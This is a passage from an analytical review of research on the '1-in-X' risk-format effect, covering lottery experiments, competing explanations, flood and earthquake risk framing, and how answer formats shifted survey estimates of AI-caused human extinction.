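| 3b | Tickets in a bowl, with picture | 5p | 47% | 68% | 0.02 |
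| 4a | Tickets in a bowl, with picture | 6p | 55% | 73% | 0.03 |
| 4b | Tickets in a bowl, with picture | 7p | 74% | 70% | 0.66 |

In studies 1a, 2a and 3a, participants rated the chance of losing before they chose. In the other studies, they chose straight away and then said how confident they were that the choice was right for them.

Across all eight studies, about 53 percent of people chose the lottery when its risk was "1 in 20" and 66 percent when it was "5 in 100". The pooled odds ratio was 1.77, with an interval from 1.36 to 2.29, and the Bayes factor was 58 in favour of an effect. Pighin and colleagues wrote that, excluding study 4b, the gap between the formats ranged from 15 to 21 percentage points. They should have excluded study 3a too, because its gap was only 3 points.

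Four of the eight results were significant at the 0.05 level. It is unsurprising that the other four were not, since a study of 130 people has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 13-point gap. The eight results also differ from one another no more than expected by chance (p = 0.48), so it is risky to theorize about why any one of them came out differently.

In all five studies that asked for confidence ratings, people who chose the lottery were less confident on average if they had read "1 in 20", and the difference was significant in two. If the format had led the most hesitant people to refuse the lottery, those who still chose it should have been more confident on average. Their lower confidence suggests that "1 in 20" made some people uneasy without changing their choice.

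### Tickets in a bowl and tickets in a picture

Study 1 gave participants only the chance of losing. In study 2, Pighin and colleagues described a ticket drawn at random from a bowl of 20 tickets with 1 losing ticket, or from a bowl of 100 with 5 losing tickets. They expected this to give people a clearer mental image of the risk. Study 3 added an icon array of all the tickets, with the losing ones in red and the winning ones in green.

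The share of people who gambled varied with the description. Among those who chose without rating the chance first, 68 percent took the lottery when they read only the chance, 38 percent when they read about the bowl, and 57 percent when they also saw the picture. The gap between "1 in 20" and "5 in 100" stayed about the same across the three descriptions (p = 0.95 for a difference). The samples were collected at different times, so the overall shifts may partly reflect differences in who took part.

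The ratings of the chance of losing, on an 11-point scale, looked more sensitive to the picture:

| Study | "1 in 20" | "5 in 100" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, chance only | 4.07 | 3.06 | 0.03 |
| 2a, bowl | 4.27 | 2.93 | 0.005 |
| 3a, bowl and picture | 3.19 | 2.70 | 0.33 |

In 2011, an icon array had removed the difference between ratings of "1 in 10" and "10 in 100", and Pighin and colleagues saw study 3a as confirming this result. Since the format still affected choices in study 3b, they concluded that a picture corrects people's judgements of a chance but not the decisions they base on it.

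The evidence for a split between judgements and choices is weak. The ratings in study 3a still differed by about 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly -0.2 to 0.5, which includes the effect in study 1a. A direct comparison with study 2a gives a p-value of about 0.18. Participants' choices in study 3a also hardly differed by format. Perhaps rating the chance with the picture in view made them think harder before choosing. Or study 3a may have found a weaker effect by chance, as small studies sometimes do.

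The evidence is better that a picture doesn't stop the format from affecting choices. Studies 3b, 4a and 4b all used a picture, and across the three, 58 percent chose the lottery when the chance was written as "1 in 20" and 70 percent when it was written as "5 in 100" (p = 0.02). Oudhoff and Timmermans had also found that icon arrays did not weaken the 1-in-X effect. But the two groups in the 2023 studies saw different pictures, one with a single red ticket among 20 and the other with five among 100. Showing both groups the same grid of 100 tickets would be a stronger test of whether a picture can help.

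### When the lottery is the better bet

Choosing the certain loss can be reasonable. Many people buy insurance because they would rather pay a little than take a gamble. But no reasonable attitude to risk can justify paying to avoid a risk described as "1 in 20" while accepting the same risk described as "5 in 100".

In study 4a, 45 percent of people who read "1 in 20" chose to lose 6 pence for certain, compared with 27 percent of those who read "5 in 100". The "1 in 20" format thus led some people to accept a worse average outcome. The extra 18 people in 100 each gave up only a penny on average, or about a fifth of a penny per participant.

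In study 4b, where the lottery was better by 2 pence, the effect disappeared. Pighin and colleagues took this as a sign that the format stops mattering once one option is clearly better. This is plausible, because wording is less likely to sway people who have a firm preference, but study 4b is weak evidence for it. The interval for its result includes the possibility that "1 in 20" put off another 12 people in 100. Pighin and colleagues also tested whether the format's effect depended on the difference in expected value, and the result was not significant (p = 0.10).

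The choices don't fit the explanation very well either. As the certain loss rose from 5 to 6 to 7 pence, the share of people who chose the lottery barely changed with "5 in 100" (68, 73 and 70 percent) but rose with "1 in 20" (47, 55 and 74 percent). If study 4b had made the better option obvious, more people in both groups should have chosen it.

The same three studies allow a rough estimate of the format's effect in money. Raising the certain loss by 2 pence increased the share who chose the lottery by 15 points, and writing "5 in 100" instead of "1 in 20" increased it by 12. The change in wording therefore had about the same effect as raising the certain loss by 1.6 pence. For a £1 stake, that is equivalent to raising the chance of losing from 5 percent to 6.6 percent, which is close to the two-point difference in people's numerical estimates in 2018. The agreement may be luck, because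 the effect of raising the certain loss narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

### Close choices and lasting behaviour

Real stakes did not make the effect smaller. When odds ratios are converted to standard deviations so that decisions can be compared with ratings, the effect on the hypothetical decisions of 2019 is about 0.15 standard deviations, less than half the effect of 0.36 on perceived probability in the same experiments. The effect on the lottery choices is about 0.31, almost as large as the average effect on ratings in the 2023 studies.

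The difference probably depends on how much else people had to consider. In the lottery, the chance of losing was nearly the only thing that mattered. Someone deciding about a holiday or a steroid also thinks about the deposit, the pain and the doctor's advice, and most of these people would have decided the same way in either format. The format changes the decisions of those who were nearly undecided. No experiment here has tested the effect of format on a choice where one option had a large and obvious advantage.

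The real-money evidence is also narrow. The stake was a pound, the chance was always 5 percent, and no participant saw it written as "5 percent". Pighin and colleagues note that the 1-in-X effect may be unusually strong at chances of about that size. They still suggest that the format could steer people towards safer investments, treatments and environmental habits. But their participants made one choice, within minutes of reading the number, whereas a habit requires making the same choice many times, usually long after people have forgotten the number.

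Ancker and colleagues reviewed health research up to 2020 and found far stronger evidence that how a number is presented affects perceptions than that it changes health behaviour or intentions. The later studies add real choices about small sums of money, but none followed participants to see whether they took a medicine for months or kept up a precaution.

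## Proposed explanations

Researchers have established that the 1-in-X effect exists, but in 2023 Pighin and colleagues wrote that there was still no conclusive explanation for it. The cause matters when applying the findings to a new kind of risk, because the proposed explanations differ on where the effect should appear.

Savadori and Pighin made the most thorough search for a cause, in ten preregistered experiments (ones whose plans are recorded before the data are collected) with about 1,600 people in all. They tested two explanations, empathy and availability, and favoured availability. They presented the work as a poster in 2025, and no full paper seems to have followed. The poster mostly reports whether each effect appeared, not how large it was, which makes the results hard to check. Evidence on the other explanations comes mainly from experiments with other aims.

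### Difficulty of calculation

One possible explanation is that people find 1-in-X ratios hard to work with and make arithmetic mistakes. The 2018 slider experiments give this little support, since the effect did not depend reliably on whether people had calculated or on how good they were with numbers. Sirota and colleagues add that such mistakes can't explain the effect on verbal scales. People don't have to convert "1 in 13" into a percentage to rate it as low, yet the effect was largest on the verbal scale.

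A subtler version is that people who are unsure what a ratio means answer near the middle of the scale. Most experiments use small risks, for which a middle answer is too high, so if 1-in-X ratios leave more people unsure, the average rating will rise. Two results fit this explanation. In 2018, people's errors on the sliders varied more with "1 in X" than with "N in NX". *From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 study of communication between doctors and patients, found that people overestimated small chances and underestimated large ones more with the 1-in-X format than with rates such as "X in 100".

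Uncertainty can't fully explain the effect, because the 1-in-X format can also move ratings away from the middle of the scale. In 2011, the average rating on an 11-point verbal scale was 6.2 for "10 in 120", slightly above the middle, and 7.5 for "1 in 12".

People who compare two 1-in-X ratios may take a different shortcut and judge the change by how much the second number changes. This can't explain the effect when people see only one ratio, but Dickson and colleagues use it to predict that the effect should reverse at around 10 percent. A rise from 2 to 5 percent changes the percentage by 3 and the second number by 30 (from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20). A rise from 10 to 20 percent changes the percentage by 10 and the second number by only 5 (from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5). In general, the second number changes more than the percentage when the two percentages multiplied together come to less than 100.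 Dickson and colleagues note that Suk and colleagues found a smaller effect above 10 percent but no reversal, and suggest that an emotional reaction to the "1" may also contribute.

### Safety in a larger group

"1 in 200" brings 200 people to mind and "5 in 1,000" brings 1,000, and readers may feel safer in the larger group. Yamaguchi found a similar tendency in 1998 and called it the group-diffusion effect. In one of his six scenarios, students imagined staying in a foreign city where an infectious disease was spreading, either alone or with a tour group. Across the scenarios, they rated their own risk lower when more people shared it, with the steepest drop between being alone and being in a group of 10. Yamaguchi attributed this to the rule of thumb that there is safety in numbers, which holds for dangers such as mugging but not for contaminated food.

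In 2011 Pighin and colleagues summarised his result as a comparison of "1 in 10" with "10 in 100". This summary is misleading because the students never read a ratio. The scenarios gave the size of the group but, as Price and Matthews point out, not how many people the threat would harm.

Price and Matthews found the effect in the United States too. They asked students to rate their chance of harm from bacteria or a carcinogen when the stated risk was 1 or 20 percent. Of the 29 who gave usable answers, only one tended to give higher ratings when more people were exposed. The researchers then replaced the threat with a lottery that picked people to win or lose $50, and students again thought they were less likely to be picked from a larger group. The prominence of the group's size explains this result more readily than a feeling of safety does, and the effect disappeared in the experiment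 that gave both numbers.

Group diffusion is a poor explanation because a 1-in-X ratio always gives both numbers. It also predicts that "3 in 48" should seem riskier than "10 in 160", but the 2011 experiments found no such difference. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2017), in *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using “1-in-X” ratios*, cite the 2014 replications as further evidence that the "1" matters rather than the growing second number. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated "x in 1000" slightly higher than "x in 100", the reverse of what group diffusion predicts.

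### Empathy with one person

People often respond more strongly to one identified victim than to a group of victims, a tendency called the identifiable-victim effect. Dickson and colleagues suggest that "1 in 100" may work in a similar way, because readers can imagine and feel for a single case. The analogy is loose, since the "1" in a ratio does not identify anyone.

Savadori and Pighin first tested whether the 1-in-X format arouses more empathy. They told 185 people that the chance of catching a new "Disease X" was either "1 in 50" or "20 in 1000", then asked how they felt towards someone who might catch it, including whether they felt tender and concerned. Both groups reported about the same empathy. An experiment of this size would detect a difference of 0.42 standard deviations about 80 percent of the time. If the format raises empathy at all, it probably raises it less than it raises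 perceived probability.

Three further experiments tested whether empathy would change the effect. In one, with 342 people, the disease threatened either younger or older adults, so that it was more personally relevant to some participants. In another, 140 people imagined being at risk and wrote a sentence about how they would feel. In the third, 144 people filled in a standard questionnaire about their general tendency to empathise. The 1-in-X effect appeared in all three experiments, and none of these factors changed it.

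These three results are weaker than they look. To show that empathy changes the effect, an experiment has to detect a difference in the effect's size between conditions, which takes far more people than detecting the effect itself. If a writing task completely removed an effect of 0.42, an experiment with 140 people in four equal groups would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, and one with 342 people about half the time.

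Studies without a victim provide stronger evidence against the empathy explanation. The effect also appears when people are told the chance of winning a lottery, and a similar effect appears when they judge a rise in immigration. In the immigration survey, the format made about the same difference whether or not people viewed immigration favourably, but an emotional reaction would presumably have depended on their views.

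In 2023 Pighin and colleagues proposed a different emotional explanation, that a picture of one losing ticket disturbs people more than a picture of five. They used it to explain why the format still affected choices when a picture seemed to have removed its effect on ratings. The evidence for that difference between choices and ratings is weak, and a lottery ticket gives people no one to empathise with. But the poster's direct measure of empathy covered feelings for another person, not fear of a loss, so this explanation remains largely untested.

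### Ease of picturing a case

People tend to judge something as more likely when examples of it come to mind easily, a tendency called the availability heuristic. The 1-in-X format may make a risk seem more likely because one affected person in a group is easy to picture. Oudhoff and Timmermans reported in 2015 that people found an event easier to imagine when they read its chance in this format.

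Pighin and colleagues connect this finding with Kirkpatrick and Epstein's older idea that people grasp small numbers more concretely than large ones. But Kirkpatrick and Epstein used the idea to explain the opposite bias, in which people prefer 10 red beans in 100 to 1 in 10. Anyone who applies it to the 1-in-X effect has to explain why grasping the numbers more concretely makes a chance seem smaller in one case and larger in the other.

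Savadori and Pighin tested availability in six experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | A familiar or an obscure disease | 1-in-X effect present, no change |
| 6 | 126 | Picturing a group and the sick people in it | 1-in-X effect present, no change |
| 7 | 125 | Ease of picturing "1 in 50" or "20 in 1000", as bare ratios or as people in a room | "1 in 50" easier |
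| 8 | 128 | Ease of picturing "3 in 50" or "60 in 1000" | No difference |
| 9 | 128 | Ease of thinking of real-life examples | "1 in 50" easier |
| 10 | 177 | Time taken to give an example | No difference |

Their evidence for availability comes from experiments 7 to 9, in which people found "1 in 50" easier to picture than "20 in 1000" and could more easily think of situations where it might apply. "3 in 50" was no easier than "60 in 1000" in either respect, although its numbers are also smaller. This matches the evidence that a ratio seems larger only when its first number is 1. If the ratios that are easier to picture also seem more probable, that ease may well be the cause.

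Ease of picturing may also be a side effect of something else, such as the simplicity of "1 in 50", that makes the ratio seem probable too. Experiments 7 to 9 measured only ease, so they can't show whether the people who found a ratio easier to picture also thought it more probable. The result for "3 in 50" is a null finding from 128 people, and a sample of that size would miss a difference of 0.42 standard deviations about a third of the time.

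When Savadori and Pighin tried to change availability directly, the results did not support their conclusion. Experiment 5 compared COVID-19 with a little-known bacterial infection. If "1 in 50" works by bringing cases to mind, it should have less effect for COVID-19, since everyone can already think of cases. But the format mattered about equally for both diseases. In experiment 6, some participants pictured either 1 sick person in a group of 50 or 20 in a group of 1,000, and the effect remained.

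These results don't rule out availability. The format and the disease might each make cases easier to bring to mind, and their effects might simply add up. The exercise in experiment 6 may also have preserved the difference it was meant to remove, because 20 sick people in a crowd of 1,000 are still harder to picture than one among 50. Both experiments were also small, with only about a one-in-five chance of detecting even the complete removal of an effect of 0.42. But Savadori and Pighin's case against empathy rests partly on similar null results, some from larger samples. If the results here don't count against availability, those shouldn't count for much against empathy either, which leaves the direct measure of empathy as the main difference between the two cases.

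Experiment 10 also counts against this explanation. Examples that come to mind more easily should usually come sooner, but people took about as long to give one for "1 in 50" as for "20 in 1000". Reading and typing speeds vary a lot, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

Other research does not clearly support the vividness explanation. In the 2023 lottery experiments, a description of tickets in a bowl changed how many people gambled, but the gap between the formats stayed about the same. *I Can See Clearly Now*, a study of how people imagine climate-related risks, describes an earlier experiment in which Bø and Wolff had people imagine future terror attacks in detail. Those people saw no more risk than any of three comparison groups. Terror attacks may already be so vivid that imagining them in detail had no further effect.

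Availability is the better supported of the two explanations on the poster, but the evidence does not show that it is the main cause. A stronger test would change how easy a ratio is to picture while keeping its wording. For example, researchers could show some readers of "20 in 1000" a short film about one patient. If availability is the cause, those readers should rate the chance about as high as readers of "1 in 50" do.

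### Gist and learned associations

Another possible cause, which Sirota and colleagues list and credit to a 2014 article by Zikmund-Fisher, is that people respond to the gist, or rough sense, of a ratio rather than to its exact figures. The gist of "1 in 50" might be "this happens to somebody", while that of "20 in 1000" might be "this happens to a few people out of a great many".

The gist explanation would explain why the effect is larger on verbal scales, since numerical scales make people attend to the figures. It also suggests that the effect should grow with time, because people usually forget exact numbers sooner than their meaning. The evidence for this growth is thin, since the effect was somewhat larger with delayed answers in 2018 but smaller in 2019, and chance or other changes to the experiments could explain both results. None of these experiments asked people to put a ratio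 into their own words, and without a separate measure of gist, the explanation can be made to fit almost any result.

Sirota and colleagues speculated in their 2017 paper that people learn what to expect from a format by seeing what it usually describes. In the 2,469 statements of risk they collected from the website of the UK's National Health Service, about 69 percent of the 1-in-X ratios expressed a chance of 10 percent or less, compared with about a third of the N-in-NX ratios and a third of the percentages. People tend to give very small chances too much weight. If they associate "1 in X" with such chances, they might overweight larger chances in that format too. But someone who has learned that "1 in X" usually describes rare events could just as easily take it as a sign that the risk is small.

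The other possibility they raised is that people associate 1-in-X ratios with severe outcomes, whose chances they tend to overestimate. The researchers sorted a random sample of 300 statements, 100 in each format, by the kind of outcome. Benefits of treatment made up 2 of the 100 statements with 1-in-X ratios, 13 of those with N-in-NX ratios and 19 of those with percentages, so all three formats mostly accompany bad news. Among chances of up to 50 percent, which can be written as either kind of ratio, both kinds described benefits equally rarely. The researchers also recorded only whether an outcome was good or bad, not how severe it was.

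Nobody seems to have tested either association. If people learn them from health information, the effect should be strongest in those who read the most of it. The 56 Italian doctors in the 2011 paper showed no effect, which suggests otherwise, though the sample was small. Researchers could test the idea directly by showing people a long series of good outcomes in the 1-in-X format and checking whether the effect shrinks.

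### An event that strikes everyone or no one

With a medical risk, "1 in 50" can mean that one patient out of 50 falls ill. If a giant asteroid has a 1-in-50 chance of hitting the Earth, either everyone suffers or no one does, so the 50 refers to imagined futures rather than people. The remaining explanations lead to different predictions about the effect in such cases.

If the 1-in-X effect depends on picturing one affected person, it should disappear for a catastrophe that would affect everyone. If picturing any single case out of 50 is enough, such as one ticket or one possible future, it should persist. The second explanation seems more likely, because people found "1 in 50" easier to picture even as a bare ratio, and in 2023 the format changed people's ratings of a lottery described only as a "1 in 20 chance", with no mention of tickets or other players. If the effect instead depends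 on how easily people recall real examples of the event, it should be weak for anything without a precedent, because people have no examples to recall however the risk is worded.

The gist explanation makes different predictions depending on which gist readers take from the wording. If they take it to mean "this happens to somebody," the effect should fade for an event without individual victims, because that reading no longer makes sense. If they have learned to associate the wording with small chances, the usual effect should appear, because the association doesn't depend on the event. If they associate it with severe outcomes, the effect should be smaller, because readers in both groups already know that the outcome could hardly be worse. Finally, if people answer near the middle of the scale when a ratio confuses them, they should do so as much for an asteroid as for malaria.

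For an event of this kind, the empathy and group diffusion explanations both predict no effect, because the number of victims and the size of the group are the same in either wording. A clear 1-in-X effect would be further evidence against them.

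## Tests of the formats on floods, earthquakes and human extinction

Floods and earthquakes are a closer parallel to human extinction than a case of malaria is, because they can strike a whole town at once. Most experiments on how to describe these disasters were not designed to test the 1-in-X effect, and the time period often changed along with the format.

### The "100-year flood"

A 100-year flood is a water level that a river reaches or exceeds once every 100 years on average. Hydrologists call the 100 years its return period. The chance of such a flood in any single year is 1 in 100, so "100-year flood", "1 in 100 years" and "1 percent a year" all describe the same risk.

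In EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, the hydrologist Richard Vogel says the return period gives many people a false sense of security because they mistake an average interval for a fixed one. GFDRR's *A 100-year flood does not only happen once every 100 years* explains that a 100-year flood can come in any year, or several years in a row.

Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether the wording encourages this mistake in two experiments, described in the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*. In the first, 243 college students saw flood levels for an imaginary creek, labelled with return periods, with percentages or only with the letters A, B and C. Some students read that the creek had last reached the 10-year level a year ago, and others read that it was ten years ago. The students then marked the likelihood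 of another such flood on a line without numbers, and the researchers converted the marks into probabilities.

If floods are independent from year to year, the date of the last one should make no difference. It did for two of the three groups:

| Label on the flood level | After a flood last year, compared with one ten years ago |
|---|---|
| Return period | Another flood seemed less likely |
| Percentage | Little difference |
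| Letter only | Another flood seemed more likely |

Grounds and colleagues call the first result the "flood is due" effect. A second experiment, with 803 people recruited online, produced the same pattern. People who read percentages still overestimated the risk, but by less than the others did, and they were not significantly less concerned about the people living near the creek. The researchers therefore preferred percentages.

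Reading a return period as a timetable could by itself produce the higher estimates that look like a 1-in-X effect. Someone who thinks a 10-year flood comes exactly every ten years should put the chance near zero a year after the last one and near 100 percent ten years after. Those answers average about 50 percent, but the true figure is 10 percent. A cleaner test would compare "a 1 in 10 chance each year" with "a 10 percent chance each year", since neither suggests a schedule.

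Ancker and colleagues found only one usable result in health research on wordings such as "1 case per 3,500 years" and judged this too little evidence to support a conclusion.

### One year or thirty

Vogel also warns that people confuse the chance in one year with the chance over many. To get the chance of at least one flood in n years, work out the chance that every year passes without one and subtract it from 1. If the yearly chance p stays constant and the years are independent, the result is

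1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one 100-year flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. Multiplying 1 percent by 30 gives 30 percent, which is too high because it counts a period with two floods twice.

| Period | Chance of at least one 100-year flood | Nearest 1-in-X ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 1 in 10 |
| 30 years | 26% | 1 in 4 |
| 100 years | 63% | None close |

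*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports two studies in which people perceived more danger from flooding when the information covered a longer period, such as 30 years, than when it covered one year. A flood is more likely over 30 years than over one, so these people were not necessarily misreading anything. But both figures can describe the same house, and someone deciding whether to buy it should reach the same decision from either. The result doesn't show whether the one-year figure makes people too relaxed or the 30-year figure makes them too worried.

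The effect of the time period is separate from the 1-in-X effect and could easily hide it. Going from one year to 30 makes the stated chance 26 times as large, while the 1-in-X format raised people's estimates of a 14 percent risk by about two percentage points in the 2018 slider experiments. An experiment that compared "1 in 100 each year" with "26 percent over 30 years" would therefore mostly measure the effect of the period. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, with each period stated in both formats.

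Keller and colleagues also found that people's own experience of flooding influenced how they interpreted the risk information. In their third study, people who had looked at photographs of houses in a flooded region perceived more risk than a control group. Keller and colleagues chose the photographs to arouse fear, but the photographs also made a flood easier to picture. Either could have raised perceived risk, so the result isn't clear support for the availability explanation of the 1-in-X effect, which depends on ease of picturing.

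The formula for converting between periods works reasonably well for floods on a river whose climate and banks stay much the same. It works poorly for AI, because the yearly chance of a catastrophe would presumably change as the technology did. Working out the chance for next year from a 10 percent chance by 2100 requires further assumptions about timing.

### Deaths in an earthquake

Henrich, McClure and Crozier (2015), in *Effects of risk framing on earthquake risk perception*, asked people to rate how risky five statements about an imaginary city seemed:

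- 1,600 dead in 500 years
- a 10 percent chance of 1,600 dead in 50 years
- 2 deaths per year
- 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people
- 19 deaths per million people

The statement with the 10 percent chance seemed riskier than the other four. Henrich and colleagues concluded that agencies should describe rare hazards by the number of deaths over a lifetime.

The comparison supports that advice only weakly. "1,600 dead in 500 years" is the closest match to the highest-rated statement, with the same death toll and the same average of 3.2 deaths a year, but it covers a period ten times as long and gives no probability. Either difference could explain its lower rating. The abstract calls all five statements logically identical, but "2 deaths per year" is well below 3.2, so people had some reason to find it less alarming.

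None of the five statements uses the 1-in-X format, so the experiment can't show whether "1 in 10" would have seemed riskier than "10 percent". Each person also rated all five statements, so this was joint rather than separate evaluation.

More concern about earthquakes did not reliably change what people wanted done about them. In a study of 173 people (Henrich, 2014, *Factors predicting citizens’ risk tolerance regarding earthquakes*), the wording affected concern but not willingness to pay tax or opinions on how firm earthquake legislation should be. Vinnell, McClure and Milfont (2017), in *Do framing messages increase support for earthquake legislation?*, found that framing affected how people judged the value of such legislation, though the effect varied with gender and previous experience of earthquakes.

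### Giving a number instead of reading one

In the flood and earthquake experiments, researchers described a risk to people and measured their impressions of it. In surveys about human extinction, people instead turn an impression into a number, so the answer format may change the number they give.

A format that makes a chance seem larger should make people more worried when they read a chance in it, but lead them to give a smaller chance when they answer in it. Suppose "1 in X" makes a chance seem 1.3 times as large as "N in 100" does, which is roughly what the lottery experiments with a real pound implied. Someone who reads "1 in 50" will then be about as worried as someone who reads "2.6 in 100". Someone whose worry matches "2 in 100" but who has to answer in the 1-in-X format will find "1 in 50" too strong and choose a smaller chance, about 1 in 65.

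A result about how a format affects people's answers therefore can't be applied directly to readers. If a survey collects an estimate of 2 percent and a newspaper prints it as "1 in 50", the estimate is the same but may seem more alarming. If the survey had used the "1 in X" format, it might have collected a different estimate.

The form of a question affects specialists' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked either for the chance that an event would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years, or for the year by which its chance would reach 10, 50 or 90 percent. Both forms ask how the same probability changes over time, so a consistent person's answers to them should agree. The form affected the results for every prediction, and the paper averaged the two versions. Both forms were about timing and used percentages, so the results don't show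 what would happen if researchers had to give a chance of extinction as "1 in X".

### From 2 percent to 1 in 30 million

The most striking result on answer formats comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. It also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whom Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, describes as college graduates, largely from the UK and US.

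Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the survey in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The public first gave their estimates as percentages. The researchers then returned to the same people, showed them eight or ten events with known chances, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer as "1 in X". The medians fell enormously:

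| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage | 1 in X, with reference events | First estimate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 1-in-X effect predicts that people who answer in that format will give lower estimates, but this drop is much larger than it predicts. Using the rough factor of 1.3 given above, an answer of 2 percent, or 1 in 50, should have become about 1 in 65. Nearly all of the drop must have another cause.

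In the second survey, people answered in a new format, saw reference events, and were answering the question for a second time. Being asked again after reading a list of mostly tiny chances could itself suggest that the first answer was too high. A group that answered twice in percentages, without reference events, would have shown how much people change their answers when simply asked again.

In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely reference events, and Karger says that several people simply chose the lowest chance still on the list. Their answers therefore depended partly on what the researchers had shown them, which is a form of anchoring, the tendency of an answer to move towards a number a person has just seen. Karger also suggests that these people may only have wanted to say the risk was very low, and so picked the bottom of the list. On that reading, "1 in 30 million"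 is closer to a verbal answer than to a calculated probability. He did not give the size of the group or the new medians, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall this explains.

The format could also matter for a reason largely unrelated to the usual 1-in-X effect. The smallest whole-number percentage above zero is 1 percent, and someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may give that answer because decimals don't occur to them. With "1 in X", they can make X as large as they like. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself in an interview as an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15 percent.

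People may also associate the formats with different ranges of probability. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued that people usually see odds used for long shots such as lotteries, and percentages for likelier events such as election results. A proposal in the same discussion would separate the effect of the format from that of the reference events. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning, and another would see fairly common events as ratios, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If only the first group gave tiny estimates of extinction risk, the likely cause would be the rare events, and if only the second group did, it would be the format.

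Reference events can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the US was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000, so the comparison helped her. He stressed that nobody yet knew whether such comparisons help on average.

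Unlike the death rate from stings, the probability of human extinction is unknown, so nobody can check whether 2 percent or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth. Avital Morris, in another post written with the institute, describes reasons to distrust both. People usually ignore very small chances or treat them as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The percentage question may therefore have made the estimate too high. But lightning strikes give no reason to think that the risk from AI is of a similar size, so there is no more reason to trust the lower estimate.

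It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts, because by 2024 the institute had not repeated the exercise with its experts or superforecasters. In the comments on the announcement, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected both groups to be affected less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that the effect could be much smaller and still matter. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 3 percent would become about 1 in 33,000.

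### Seven ranges at Harvard

Respondents to a survey at Harvard in March 2026 answered in another format, by choosing between ranges. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

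In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They chose one of seven ranges, with boundaries at 5, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent. Each range had a short description, such as "roughly a coin flip" for 40–60 percent.

Before the talk, the median answer was 40–60 percent, which Kestin and Soares counted as 50. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers had answered a nearly identical question by writing in a number of their choice, and their median was 5 percent. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

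Replacing exact answers with the middle of a range can't explain much of this gap. Kestin and Soares would have counted a median of 5 percent as 12.5, the middle of their 5–20 percent range. This method can't move any answer by more than 10 points, but the two surveys' averages, 50.5 and 16.2 percent, differ by 34 points.

The ranges may have had a larger effect on people's answers. Only one of the seven lies below 5 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4 percent. The median answer was the middle option, which people might also choose when they have no idea. Each range also had a description, so some people may have chosen by the description and paid little attention to the percentages.

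The surveys also differed in other ways, most of which Kestin and Soares list themselves:

- The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The other respondents were AI researchers, and the 2023 survey assigned its questions at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, so these 1,321 had not picked the extinction question out of special interest.
- The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The 2023 question did not, and people who expect governments to step in would have reason to give a lower number there.
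- AI systems improved a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys.

Answers to another question suggest that the audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys that used the same sentence, 70 percent of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Different ranges can't explain that gap, although the passage of time might explain some of it. Familiarity with the arguments did not reliably predict people's estimates before the talk, so the high numbers don't seem to have come mainly from newcomers.

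The ranges also distort the apparent effect of the talk. Afterwards the median answer was in the 60–80 percent range, counted as 70, which looks like a rise of 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. A median of ranges can move only by jumping to another range, so a few people near the boundary can shift it a long way. To measure the effect of the ranges, researchers could randomly give half of one audience the seven options and the other half a blank box, with the same question and the same assumption about companies.

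## Stating a chance that AI will cause extinction

Most published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are percentages, but one of the most quoted uses the 1-in-X format, and some writers convert other people's percentages into it. Writers who repeat an estimate also make changes that can matter more than the format, such as leaving out the words "more than".

### The researcher surveys

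AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Each person who answered a question about extinction saw one of three versions, assigned at random, and wrote in a number.

| Chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from: | Answers | Median | Mean |
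|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

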